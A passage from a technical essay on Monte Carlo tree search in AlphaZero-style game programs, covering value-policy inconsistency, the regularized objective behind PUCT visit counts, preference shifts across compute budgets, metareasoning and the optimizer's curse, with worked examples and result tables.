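Here z is the final result of the game, v is the network's value, π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The first term pushes v toward z, the second pushes p toward π, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. No term compares v with p, so nothing forces them to agree in positions missing from the training data.

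To measure the contradiction, Grupen and colleagues converted the values of the positions one move ahead into a second set of move probabilities:

q(a) = exp(v(sₐ)) / Σ exp(v(s_b))

where sₐ is the position after move a and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the search's probabilities and the value-based ones are identical and grows as they separate.

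A positive divergence does not prove a contradiction, because values lie between −1 and 1 and q can therefore never strongly favor one move. Suppose one of nine moves wins, the other eight lose, and the value network scores all nine perfectly. Then q gives the winning move a probability of only 0.48, and a search that correctly puts all its probability on that move has a divergence of 0.73. This limit on q may explain why a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had a high divergence even though it made almost no large value errors.

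Grupen and colleagues proposed two changes to training. During self-play, the program sometimes picks its move from q instead of from the search, so that the value network's estimates affect the games it learns from. The program also adds to its training data the rotated, reflected or color-swapped copy of each position whose value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, the changes roughly halved the divergence and cut the average value error in unfamiliar positions from 1.44 to 0.64.

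For the larger games, they found difficult positions by making AlphaZero play the move it rated lowest, and kept endgame positions with large value errors. On these, the new training had the following effect:

| Game | Divergence before | Divergence after | Value error before | Value error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

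The divergence fell by 76% in the first game and 56.5% in the second. These figures probably overstate the new method's improvement somewhat, because the positions were chosen from those where the original AlphaZero made mistakes. The results for ordinary tic-tac-toe do not have this bias, because they cover every legal position.

Both versions played tic-tac-toe perfectly when they could search, so large differences in evaluator quality did not affect the results. The combined system's choices were consistent with ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, although its evaluator's scores were not. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a search often reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, and good play avoids many of the positions that the network misjudges. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adds that AlphaZero played considerably worse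 when it chose moves from its policy network without search.

A program that gets perfect results against a perfect opponent may still play badly in positions that such an opponent never reaches. Grupen and colleagues suggest that these hidden flaws may help explain why strong Go programs lose to weak but specialized opponents, though they did not test this on Go.

### A newer Leela network

The two main studies date from 2023. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined a more recent Leela network that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's inner layers find the winning move but its final policy ranks another move higher. In 97.0% of them, the value output scored the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy's choice.

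The value output evaluates positions one move later, so this only looks like the contradiction in AlphaZero. At the puzzle position itself, both outputs indicate that the player is probably not winning. The value output gives an average winning probability of 21.6% there and 75.6% after the winning move.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked the Bellman equation for the network's own policy. The average winning probabilities were close, at 21.6% from the direct scores and 23.0% from the successors' scores. The direct scores put the average probability of a draw 6.2 percentage points higher than the successors' scores did. Since these are averages over thousands of puzzles, errors in individual positions may have cancelled out.

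The network's estimates violate the Bellman equation for optimal play on the same puzzles. The average winning probability it assigns rises by at least 54 percentage points from a position to its best successor. Its estimates are therefore roughly consistent with its own flawed policy but not with good play. Its low scores also underestimate how well Leela plays with search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training, it visited the winning move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles.

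The search succeeds because the value output is inconsistent from one move to the next. If the output had been as low after the winning move as it was before, the search would have abandoned that move.

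## What does Monte Carlo tree search optimize?

Leela's search found winning moves that the network's prior policy had ranked lower, because the search also used the network's value estimates. The objective such a search maximizes depends on how it weighs those estimates against the policy.

### One simulation

For each move a in a position it has reached, AlphaZero's search stores the network's prior probability p(a), the number of visits n(a), and the average value Q(a) of the simulations that went through that move. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

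Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves the prior favors and shrinks as the search visits them. Researchers call this selection rule PUCT.

When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it, and the network supplies its value and prior policy. If the game is over, the value comes from the rules instead. The search then carries this value back up the path, updating each move's visit count and average value. In a two-player game, it reverses the sign at every turn because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

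As an example, suppose the A/B agent has c = 1 and priors of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose also that the task ends at the two successors, and that their scores of 0.2 and 0.7 are correct under the rules. Unvisited moves start with an average of 0, and the first tie goes to the move with the higher prior.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Move taken | Value found | New average for that move |
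|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.57 | A | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | B | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.90 | B | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | B | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | B | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The first simulation stops at A because A is new, and the second continues to A's successor. B's bonus grows while B goes unvisited, and by the fourth simulation the bonus is large enough for the search to choose B. After seven simulations, B has four visits and A has three. A's average is still 0.33, above its true value of 0.2, because it includes the network's original score of 0.6.

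In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. In training games, it picks moves at random with probabilities proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), where n(a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is the temperature (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026). When τ is 1, the probabilities equal the shares of visits, and when τ is near 0, AlphaZero nearly always picks the most visited move. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the older algorithm UCT, which has no prior and returns the move with the highest average value.

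### The objective behind the visit counts

AlphaZero's designers wrote the PUCT rule by hand and did not derive it from an objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an objective that it approximately maximizes. Let k be the number of legal moves, and define each move's share of the visits as

y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (k + N)

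This counts one extra visit per move, to avoid dividing by zero. Also define

λ = c · √N / (k + N)

Substituting these into the PUCT rule turns the score of a move into

Q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a)

Now consider this function of the visit shares:

F(y) = Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

where KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/y(a)) is the KL divergence between the prior and the shares. The slope of F with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ · p(a)/y(a), which is the PUCT score again. Each simulation therefore adds a visit to the move whose extra visit would raise F fastest. (A visit to one move also lowers the shares of the others, but this doesn't affect which move comes first.)

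At the maximum of F, no shift of visits from one move to another can help, so the slopes of all the moves must equal some common number α. Solving for the shares gives

y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is slightly above the highest Q(a), at the level that makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe this solution as the policy that makes the PUCT scores of all moves equal. They illustrate it with two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. The scores of the two machines approach each other as play continues, and the search never abandons the worse machine. Its share of the plays falls in proportion to 1/√N.

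If the solution's target shares stayed fixed, no move's share of visits would differ from its target by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), which is 3.5 percentage points with k = 30 legal moves and N = 800 simulations. The visit shares and the target shares both add up to 1, so at least one move is always at or below its target, and the PUCT rule always picks such a move. A move can therefore overshoot its target by at most one visit. In a real search, the targets shift because the averages change and λ shrinks, so the bound is only a guide to how quickly the counts can catch up.

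### Value against the prior

The first term of F is the estimated value of choosing a move at random with probabilities y. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the network's prior policy. λ falls roughly as 1/√N once N exceeds the number of legal moves.

The penalty can decide which move the system plays. Suppose a position has two moves with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the search estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.6. With c = 1 and 100 simulations, the formula gives the first move 68% of the visits, so the system plays the move with the lower estimated value. With 1,600 simulations and the same values, the second move would get 78%. In general, the most visited move has the highest ratio of p(a) to α − Q(a), so a large enough prior can make up for a lower value.

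At a fixed budget, this still gives a ranking without cycles of the moves in a position. But F is not an expected utility over the game's outcomes, because the penalty depends on which moves the network favors, not on what they lead to. If all moves have the same value, the solution is the prior, so two moves that lead to the same position can get very different shares.

The prior also has more influence deeper in the tree, where positions have fewer visits and λ is larger. The average value of a move at the root is the value of continuing with these prior-weighted choices rather than the best ones. Grill and colleagues note that this average slightly underestimates the value of the policy the search would follow if it started from those deeper positions.

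MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches inside a learned model. Rewards in Atari games have no common scale, so *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) rescales Q(a) to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. An extreme value anywhere in the tree therefore changes how much prior probability it takes to offset a given difference in value. If two moves have the lowest and highest values in the tree, 0.5 and 0.6, the gap between them becomes 1 after rescaling. If the search then finds a position worth 0 on another branch, the gap shrinks to about 0.17, even though the two moves are still worth 0.5 and 0.6.

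### Replacing the counts with the exact solution

If F describes well what the visit counts are for, using its exact maximum should work at least as well as using the counts. Grill and colleagues tested this on a scaled-down version of MuZero. They replaced the visit-based rule with the exact maximum in three places: choosing actions in the environment, choosing actions inside the search tree, and setting the training target for the network's policy.

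The version with all three changes scored far higher than the original on the Atari game Ms. Pacman when both ran 5 simulations per decision. Most of the gain came from the change to the training target. Five visits divided among up to 18 actions give only coarse shares, and untried actions get a share of zero, whereas the exact solution gives every action a share that reflects its value and prior. The two versions scored similarly from about 24 simulations. At 50, the modified version scored only slightly higher, mostly because of the change inside the tree, where deeper positions still have few visits.

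Grill and colleagues also used four simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. The modified version scored 644 against the original's 533 at making a two-legged robot run. On the other three tasks the scores were within 2% of each other, and the original was marginally ahead on two. These are averages over only three training runs. Still, the exact solution did as well or better nearly everywhere, even though they had tuned the settings for the original MuZero. This is decent evidence that the visit counts approximate the exact solution and have no other useful effect.

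### Searches with other objectives

Frankston and Howard extend the idea by computing the exact solution at every position in the tree, from the leaves up. They divide simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior rather than by PUCT score, so the network can evaluate many positions at once.

Their small example shows why the values must come from optimized choices at every level. Going left from the root earns 1, and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The right branch is worth −0.5 under the uniform prior, so a search that used this value would go left. With 1,003 simulations, the exact solution at the second choice gives the −3 move a probability of 0.4%. The right branch is then worth 1.98, and the root policy goes right 98.4% of the time.

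In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, this search lost to the ordinary one by an average of 4 discs, probably because it doesn't adapt its tree to what it finds. With 512 simulations it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary one.

Other searches change the penalty. Grill and colleagues show that UCT, with an added prior, fits the same scheme with a different measure of divergence, and Frankston and Howard consider the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The solutions compare as follows, with λ standing for whatever weight each method uses:

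| Penalty | Method | Share of visits for each move |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p, y) | AlphaZero | λ · p / (α − Q) |
| 2 − 2 Σ √(p · y) | UCT with a prior | λ² · p / (α − Q)² |
| KL(y, p) | Swapped divergence | proportional to p · exp(Q/λ) |

These formulas differ mainly in how they treat bad moves. Over N simulations, visits to a bad move grow like √N in AlphaZero but only like log N in UCT. With the swapped divergence, its share falls exponentially, which Frankston and Howard think "probably punishes the least-favored actions too much." If the prior is uniform, the swapped divergence becomes the penalty used in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The system then trades off value against spreading its choices evenly, rather than against agreeing with the network.

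*Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Schramm and Boularias, 2024) instead penalizes uneven coverage of the state space. The solution has the same form as AlphaZero's, but uses the volume of space nearest to each state in place of the prior. When no state looks better than another, the search expands states in proportion to that volume, as a standard robot path planner does. It outperformed AlphaZero on several robot navigation problems where the hard part is finding distant regions.

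*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) leaves exploration mostly unchanged but replaces the average return in the value term with a risk-sensitive measure. This changes the objective more directly, since it alters how the system ranks outcomes even with unlimited simulations.

*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out a different defect in AlphaZero, which can fail to improve on its prior if the search doesn't visit every move at the root. The Gumbel variants of AlphaZero and MuZero sample root moves without replacement, so a small simulation budget isn't used up on the same few moves. They also replace AlphaZero's hand-designed selection rules with ones based on policy improvement. They match the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and with few simulations they do significantly better than earlier versions.

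### Averages, maxima and minima

AlphaZero's search averages the values it finds, while alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, computes a minimax value. At each position, alpha-beta keeps only the best score for the player to move, the maximum on one player's turns and the minimum on the other's.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that averaging suits neural networks better than minimax does. Networks can make odd errors in individual positions. Averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel these errors, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root.

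If ten positions are all worth 0.5 and an evaluator scores them with independent errors that are typically about 0.1 in size, the average of the ten scores will typically be off by about 0.03, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The maximum will be about 0.65 on average, because it is the score of the position the evaluator overrated most. The minimum will be too low by the same amount on average. In a two-player game, maxima and minima alternate, so their biases partly offset each other, but there is no reason for them to cancel exactly.

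The argument assumes that the errors are independent. If the evaluator overrates all ten positions by 0.1, their average is also 0.1 too high. Positions in the same subtree usually look alike, so a network that misjudges one will often misjudge its neighbors in the same direction.

Averaging also introduces an error. If one reply wins and nine lose, the position is a win for the player to move, but a plain average treats it as nearly lost. Tree search reduces this error by visiting the better replies more often, which gives them more weight. As the visits concentrate on one reply, the average approaches the maximum and protects less against individual evaluation errors. A very long search can therefore settle on a line of play because the evaluator overrates its final position. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) makes this tradeoff adjustable by replacing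 the average with a power mean, which equals the ordinary average when the power is 1 and approaches the maximum as the power grows.

Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT, alpha-beta and two kinds of random sampling on artificial games in which each move has a random value and the sum of the values decides the winner. The game trees had either two moves per position and 20 levels, or eight moves per position and eight levels. UCT needed about as many evaluations as alpha-beta to find the correct move. Random sampling with minimax chose the wrong move more often than random sampling with plain averages, even though only the minimax version would eventually have found the correct move. The games had exact final results, so the errors came from limited sampling, not from a learned evaluator.

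### Convergence and its limits

UCT's bonus for a move a is proportional to √(log N / n(a)). The bonus grows without limit while the search ignores the move, so UCT tries every move infinitely often. For problems of fixed length with rewards between 0 and 1, Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that the bias of the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of simulations, and that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero.

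Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof was incomplete. It relied on an independence condition that fails in a tree, where the results at one position depend on the search's earlier choices further down. They proved convergence for a version with a bonus proportional to N^(1/4) / √n(a), in problems without chance transitions. If the search always looks H steps ahead and then consults an evaluator, the expected estimate differs from the true value by at most

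γ^H · ε + a term that shrinks as 1/√n

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the evaluator's largest value error in any state. More simulations remove only the second term. In the limit the search computes exactly what the evaluator's scores imply H steps ahead, and inherits whatever error they contain. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, up to 82% of the largest error can remain. Board games have no discount, so lookahead alone gives no such reduction. A search there can be sure of the true value only where it reaches the end of the game.

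Convergence can also take an extremely long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a decision problem in which the agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping immediately gives a reward slightly below 1, each later stop gives less than the one before, and only continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search has reached the end, continuing always looks worse than stopping, so the search continues only when the exploration bonus outweighs the difference.

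That difference is at least 1/D at every step. For AlphaZero's rule, this means the visits needed at one step grow with the square of the visits needed at the next, so the number is squared repeatedly over many steps. UCT is even slower. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to AlphaGo and its successors. With 20 steps, a constant of 4 and a prior that gives both actions equal probability, AlphaZero's rule needs at least 2^2048 simulations to find the best path. Trying every path in a tree of that depth would take about a million.

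Coquelin and Munos blame excessive optimism. The bonus is supposed to make each score an upper limit on a move's possible value, but the score can fall below that value because the average for a branch can stay too low until the search explores it properly. They propose larger bonuses near the root, which avoid the worst delays but make the search sample both actions almost equally for a very long time, even when one branch is plainly better.

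These bounds describe bad cases. Orseau and Munos point out that the bounds don't apply in a deterministic environment if the search never revisits a finished game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT worked so well in Go with a limited number of simulations.

Little of the classical guarantee applies to AlphaZero. Shah and colleagues note that their bonus resembles the one in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, but their theorem does not cover AlphaGo Zero's formula or its learned prior. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) shows that search with learned values and priors converges to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. However, this result is for games where both players move at once, and the search uses a different selection rule from AlphaZero's.

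The prior can make the search much faster or much slower. In the stop-or-continue problem, a network that strongly favored continuing would lead the search to the end almost immediately. A network that gives the best move a tiny probability delays its discovery, and a probability of zero removes the bonus. Suppose the best move has a prior of 0.0001 and an initial average of 0, and the search values the leading alternative at 0.5. With c = 2.5, the search needs about four million simulations before it tries the best move once.

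## Does a search agent have one preference ordering across compute budgets?

A strong prior can make a search choose differently as its budget grows, even if its estimates never change. In the earlier position with two moves, Left and Right, suppose the network gives Left a prior of 0.9 and Right 0.1, the search values them at 0.50 and 0.60, and c = 1. The system plays Left with 100 simulations and Right with 1,600.

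The switch comes where the two moves get equal shares of the visits. Each share is λ · p / (α − Q), so setting both to one half gives

α − 0.50 = 1.8 · λ

α − 0.60 = 0.2 · λ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.10 = 1.6 · λ, so λ = 0.0625. With two legal moves, λ = √N / (2 + N), which falls to 0.0625 at about 252 simulations, where the lead switches from Left to Right. This switch point depends heavily on the settings. Raising c to 1.5 moves it to about 572 simulations, and halving the gap in value while keeping c at 1 moves it to about 1,020.

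In the A/B search, by contrast, the preference reversed because new leaves changed the values. A perfect evaluator would have prevented that reversal, but not the one between Left and Right, which happens even if 0.50 and 0.60 are exactly correct.

The played move can also change later than the values do. B's average was higher than A's after the fourth simulation, but B did not lead in visits until the seventh. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* notes that visit counts may need many more simulations to reflect a promising new leaf, whereas the exact solution reflects it immediately.

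### Two agents, or one that learns?

Each budget arguably defines a different agent. The function F contains λ, which depends on the number of simulations N, so a search with 100 simulations and one with 1,600 maximize different functions even when they agree on every value.

As with the A/B system, a trader who controlled the thinking time could charge for swaps in both directions, but here the values would not have to change. Suppose the system starts with the option to play Right, each swap costs 0.05 in units of value, and the priors stay the same. The trader first offers Left and allows 100 simulations. With that budget, the prior makes up for a deficit of up to 0.157, and Left is only 0.15 behind after the fee, so the system pays to swap. The trader then offers Right back and allows 1,600 simulations. The prior now makes up for only 0.04, and Right is 0.05 ahead after the fee, so the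 system pays to swap back and ends up 0.10 poorer.

This trade works only if the system discards its longer search before the next offer. If it kept its simulations, N could only grow and λ could only fall, so with fixed values it would switch to Right once and stay there. Some programs do keep part of their search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes one that carries over 60% of the visits in the relevant part of the tree after each move.

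An agent can change its choice without changing its preferences. Someone who picks a restaurant, reads the reviews and picks another still wants a good dinner. Likewise, a chess program could rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss at every budget, and choose a different move after a longer search because it has better information about its moves.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves a formal version of this for an agent that assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know and updates them by Bayes' rule. One more computation never lowers the expected quality of such an agent's final decision, leaving aside the resources the computation uses. The agent could always ignore the result and decide as before, so making the best use of the result cannot be worse on average.

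The reply holds for a real search only if the terminal reward is fixed, so that every budget serves the same goal, and the search values converge to the truth. The rules of chess fix the reward, but convergence is harder to guarantee. *Chess AI* (2021) says that Stockfish would converge to the optimal line given infinite time, because it stops pruning a line once its search passes a certain depth. But a search that always stops before the end of the game inherits its evaluator's errors. More simulations may then not give it better information about the game, and a deeper search can choose a worse move.

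It is less clear that the reply covers Left and Right. One could treat the prior as evidence, which deserves more weight while the search values are still noisy. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, derive a rule on this basis. They start from each move's advantage A, meaning its estimated value minus the average value under the current policy. They shrink the advantage by the factor

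w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is the variance they expect among the true advantages. The resulting policy gives each move a probability proportional to p · exp(w · A / β), where β sets how strongly the policy holds to the prior. If an estimate is very noisy, w is close to 0 and the estimate hardly counts. In 9×9 Go and chess, among other tasks, the rule and its approximations improved overall performance. The derivation assumes that the errors are unbiased and independent, which an evaluator that misjudges a whole family of positions would violate.

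AlphaZero's λ depends on the number of simulations, not on how noisy the values are. Suppose Left and Right both end the game immediately, with scores of 0.50 and 0.60 set by the rules. One visit to each move reveals its exact value, and later visits add no information. The visit counts still favor Left until about 252 simulations, so better information can't explain the switch to Right.

The weakening prior matters mostly between moves whose estimated values are close. If Left draws for a value of 0 and Right wins for a value of 1, the formula favors Right at every budget once the search has tried both moves.

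### Putting a price on thinking

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose a standard of rationality that accounts for limited computation. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant given its information, which is impossible in any interesting environment because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it started thinking. Convergence theorems for search guarantee at most calculative rationality, and Russell and Subramanian remark that a calculatively rational chess program might take 10^50 times too long to choose its move.

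Their alternative is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The best chess program for a slow machine may choose different moves from the best one for a fast machine, although both have the same utility function. By this standard, disagreement between budgets is not a fault in itself, as long as each program makes the best use of its budget. A program that faced the trader above would presumably do better if it remembered its longer search.

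Bounded optimality applies to whole programs, while an older idea, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, applies to single decisions. It means maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A chess program that met this standard would run whichever search finds the best move within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian point out in a footnote that the program might reject this move if it deliberated further. They doubt that any agent can fully meet the standard, since choosing which search to run also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

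Approximations to it are the subject of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to compute next. The usual starting point is Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 work, which assigns a value to each possible computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all this computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts.

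For example, suppose an agent values Left at 0.50 and Right at 0.60, and one computation would reveal that Left is really worth either 0.30 or 0.70, with equal probability. Without the computation, the agent takes Right and expects 0.60. With it, the agent gets 0.70 half the time and 0.60 otherwise, or 0.65 on average. The computation adds 0.05, so it is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If it could only reveal 0.45 or 0.55, it would add nothing, because the agent would take Right in either case.

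Tuisov separates two objectives that a search might have. With a fixed budget, the search minimizes the expected loss from its final choice and may not exceed the budget. With priced computation, it minimizes

expected loss + price · computation used

The loss here is the value of the best move minus the value of the chosen one. The version that penalizes thinking time gives the agent one objective for every amount of thinking. The agent thinks longer when the penalty is low or the decision is close, but its ranking of outcomes combined with time penalties stays the same.

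*Selecting Computations* (2014) shows that an optimal policy can compute for longer than the decision is worth, and may even compute forever. Simple approximations can instead stop too early. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) explains that an agent that considers only one more sample at a time will often estimate that sample's value as zero, because one sample may be unable to change which action looks best even when several together could.

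AlphaZero's PUCT score includes no penalty for running a simulation and no estimate of the chance that the simulation will change the move played. In the game where Left and Right give rewards of exactly 0.50 and 0.60, a metareasoner would stop after seeing both results and play Right.

UCT has the same limitation. Tuisov derives it from the value of computation by treating each position in the tree as a separate decision and replacing the expected improvement with an optimistic bound on each move's value. This discards the gaps between the values at the root and the probability that a discovery deep in the tree will affect the choice at the root. The loss seems to matter in practice, since *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which selecting root moves by the value of information significantly improved on UCT.

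Sandmann and colleagues describe a limited stopping rule in Leela, which ends a search early once no other move can overtake the most visited one. This skips simulations that can't affect the choice, but the budget is still set externally.

Braun tried three ways of adapting the amount of search to the position during training and kept none of them. Concentrated visits were a poor sign that a search was finished, because positions with moderately concentrated visits often gained the most from further search. A learned predictor of how much search each position needed produced programs about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker (a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%). A learned stopping rule skipped about 14% of the search with no measurable effect on strength, but sped up the training cycle by only about 3%. These experiments were about generating training data, so adaptive search might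 still help in a match.

### How often the chosen move changes

Braun also found that the program, using the same network, chose different moves with 600 visits and with 10,000 in 27.6% of positions.

Older programs with handwritten evaluators also changed their choices often. Heinz (1999) studied the chess programs DarkThought and Crafty, which search one half-move deeper at each iteration. At depths of 11 to 14 half-moves, a new best move still appeared in 16% of searches on average. Only 30% to 50% of these were moves the program had never ranked first before. The rest were returns to an earlier choice, so the preferred move can go back and forth within a single search. A trader who could interrupt the search at will would therefore have a chance to exploit these reversals, even if the program kept everything in memory.

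However, the fees would usually have to be tiny. *Experimental Results*, which details Heinz's study, attributes many of these returns to several good moves having nearly equal scores. Chess has only three results, so two such moves often lead to the same one under perfect play, and switching between them then doesn't reverse any preference over results. The share of changed moves in Braun's test therefore overstates the share of true reversals between those two budgets, though nobody knows by how much.

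Playing strength is better evidence that the changes are improvements, because it depends on the results of games. Braun trained the network from scratch in 2.5 days on eight GPUs and tested it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits:

| Searches per move | Elo | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
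| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

In a separate test at 200 to 1,600 visits, performance rose by about 81 points per doubling. The gains in the table clearly shrink as the budget grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes performance as linear in the logarithm of test-time compute, which is a fair approximation over a short range. Some of the decline may come from running several simulations at once at the two largest budgets, because each simulation then uses slightly less information.

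Stockfish shows a similar pattern. In an older test in *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, a version with eight times as much time gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, and lost only 5 of 1,000 games. A 1% increase in speed added 2.1 points in games with a base time of 10 seconds per side, but only 1.4 points at 60 seconds. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that 9×9 Go programs became stronger with more simulations at test time.

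Moves chosen after longer searches win more games on average, as one would expect if the program kept the same goal and gained information. But many individual changes of move may still be for the worse, and others may reflect only the prior's declining weight.

### What a test would have to hold fixed

A test for a single ordering would vary only the compute budget. It would keep the network's weights and the constant c fixed, and have the program play its most visited move without added noise, as Leela does outside training. Each search would start from an empty tree, because a "100-simulation" search could otherwise include thousands of visits from earlier searches. The test would also fix the number of simulations run at once. In Braun's tests, running sixteen at a time lowered playing strength by about 45 Elo points with 1,000 simulations per move, but by about 235 with 100. For Stockfish,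 the test would also fix the size of the memory that stores earlier results, since cutting it from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered playing strength by about 48 points in games with a base time of 60 seconds.

A comparison across budgets has to use the same set of positions at every budget, because how often the best move changes with deeper search depends on the phase of the game. *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* found that Crafty's best move kept changing in about 20% of opening positions up to the deepest iteration. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* found markedly fewer changes in late middlegames and endgames from the ninth iteration onward.

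The tester must also decide which outcomes to distinguish, and win, draw and loss may be too coarse. Braun's search multiplies values by 0.99 for every half-move, so a win 40 half-moves away counts for 0.67. Leela can also add a small bonus for shorter wins. Either program may prefer a quick win to a slow one at every budget, and a test that treated all wins as equal would miss this preference.

Endgames with known results would make the best test positions, because the tester could pick moves that lead to different outcomes and ignore switches between equally good ones. The tester should record the values, priors and visit counts at each budget. When the choice changes, the tester can recalculate the visit shares with the values from the longer search and λ from the shorter one. If this still gives the old choice, the new values were not enough to cause the switch without the prior's lower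 weight. If it gives the new choice, the values were enough, and the known result shows whether they became more accurate. The clearest evidence against a single ordering would be a program that chose the worse of two moves at a small budget, although it had already established the exact results of both, and chose the better one at a large budget.

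## When does more search amplify the evaluator's errors?

Programs won more games in Braun's matches when they searched longer, so longer searches improve a program's choices on average. But a longer search also uses the evaluator more often, and one badly wrong score can decide the move. Whether the extra search helps depends on how large the evaluator's errors are and how they are spread across the options and the game tree.

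### Picking the highest of many scores

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, as in the earlier example of ten equally good positions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest score among ten equally good options exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the error. Among 100 options, the average excess is about 2.5 standard deviations. This is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

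The curse does not require normal errors or equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option that is really best. Then

score(a) − value(a) ≥ score(a) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a's score is at least as high as b's. If the scores are right on average, the last quantity averages zero, so the first quantity averages at least zero.

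The winning option is overrated less when the options truly differ in value, though the overrating shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the winner is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overrating is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22), and the best option scores highest 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

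Adding inferior candidates does harm because the search may pick one that the evaluator overrates. If all the options are equally good, overrating the winner does no harm, since any choice is fine. Suppose one option is better than all the others by one standard deviation of the evaluator's error. It outscores a single rival 76% of the time, but it gets the highest score against 99 rivals only about 8% of the time, because one of them will usually have a large error in its favor.

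In a tree, this also favors moves with many continuations. A one-player planner might give each first move the highest score it has found among the final states behind that move. If one move leads to a single final state and the other to 100, and all 101 states are equally good, the second move's score is about 2.5 standard deviations higher on average, only because the planner had more scores to pick from. The planner would still choose the second move about two-thirds of the time if the first were really better by two standard deviations. The same effect can arise when a search picks among a language model's scores or a learned simulator's predictions.

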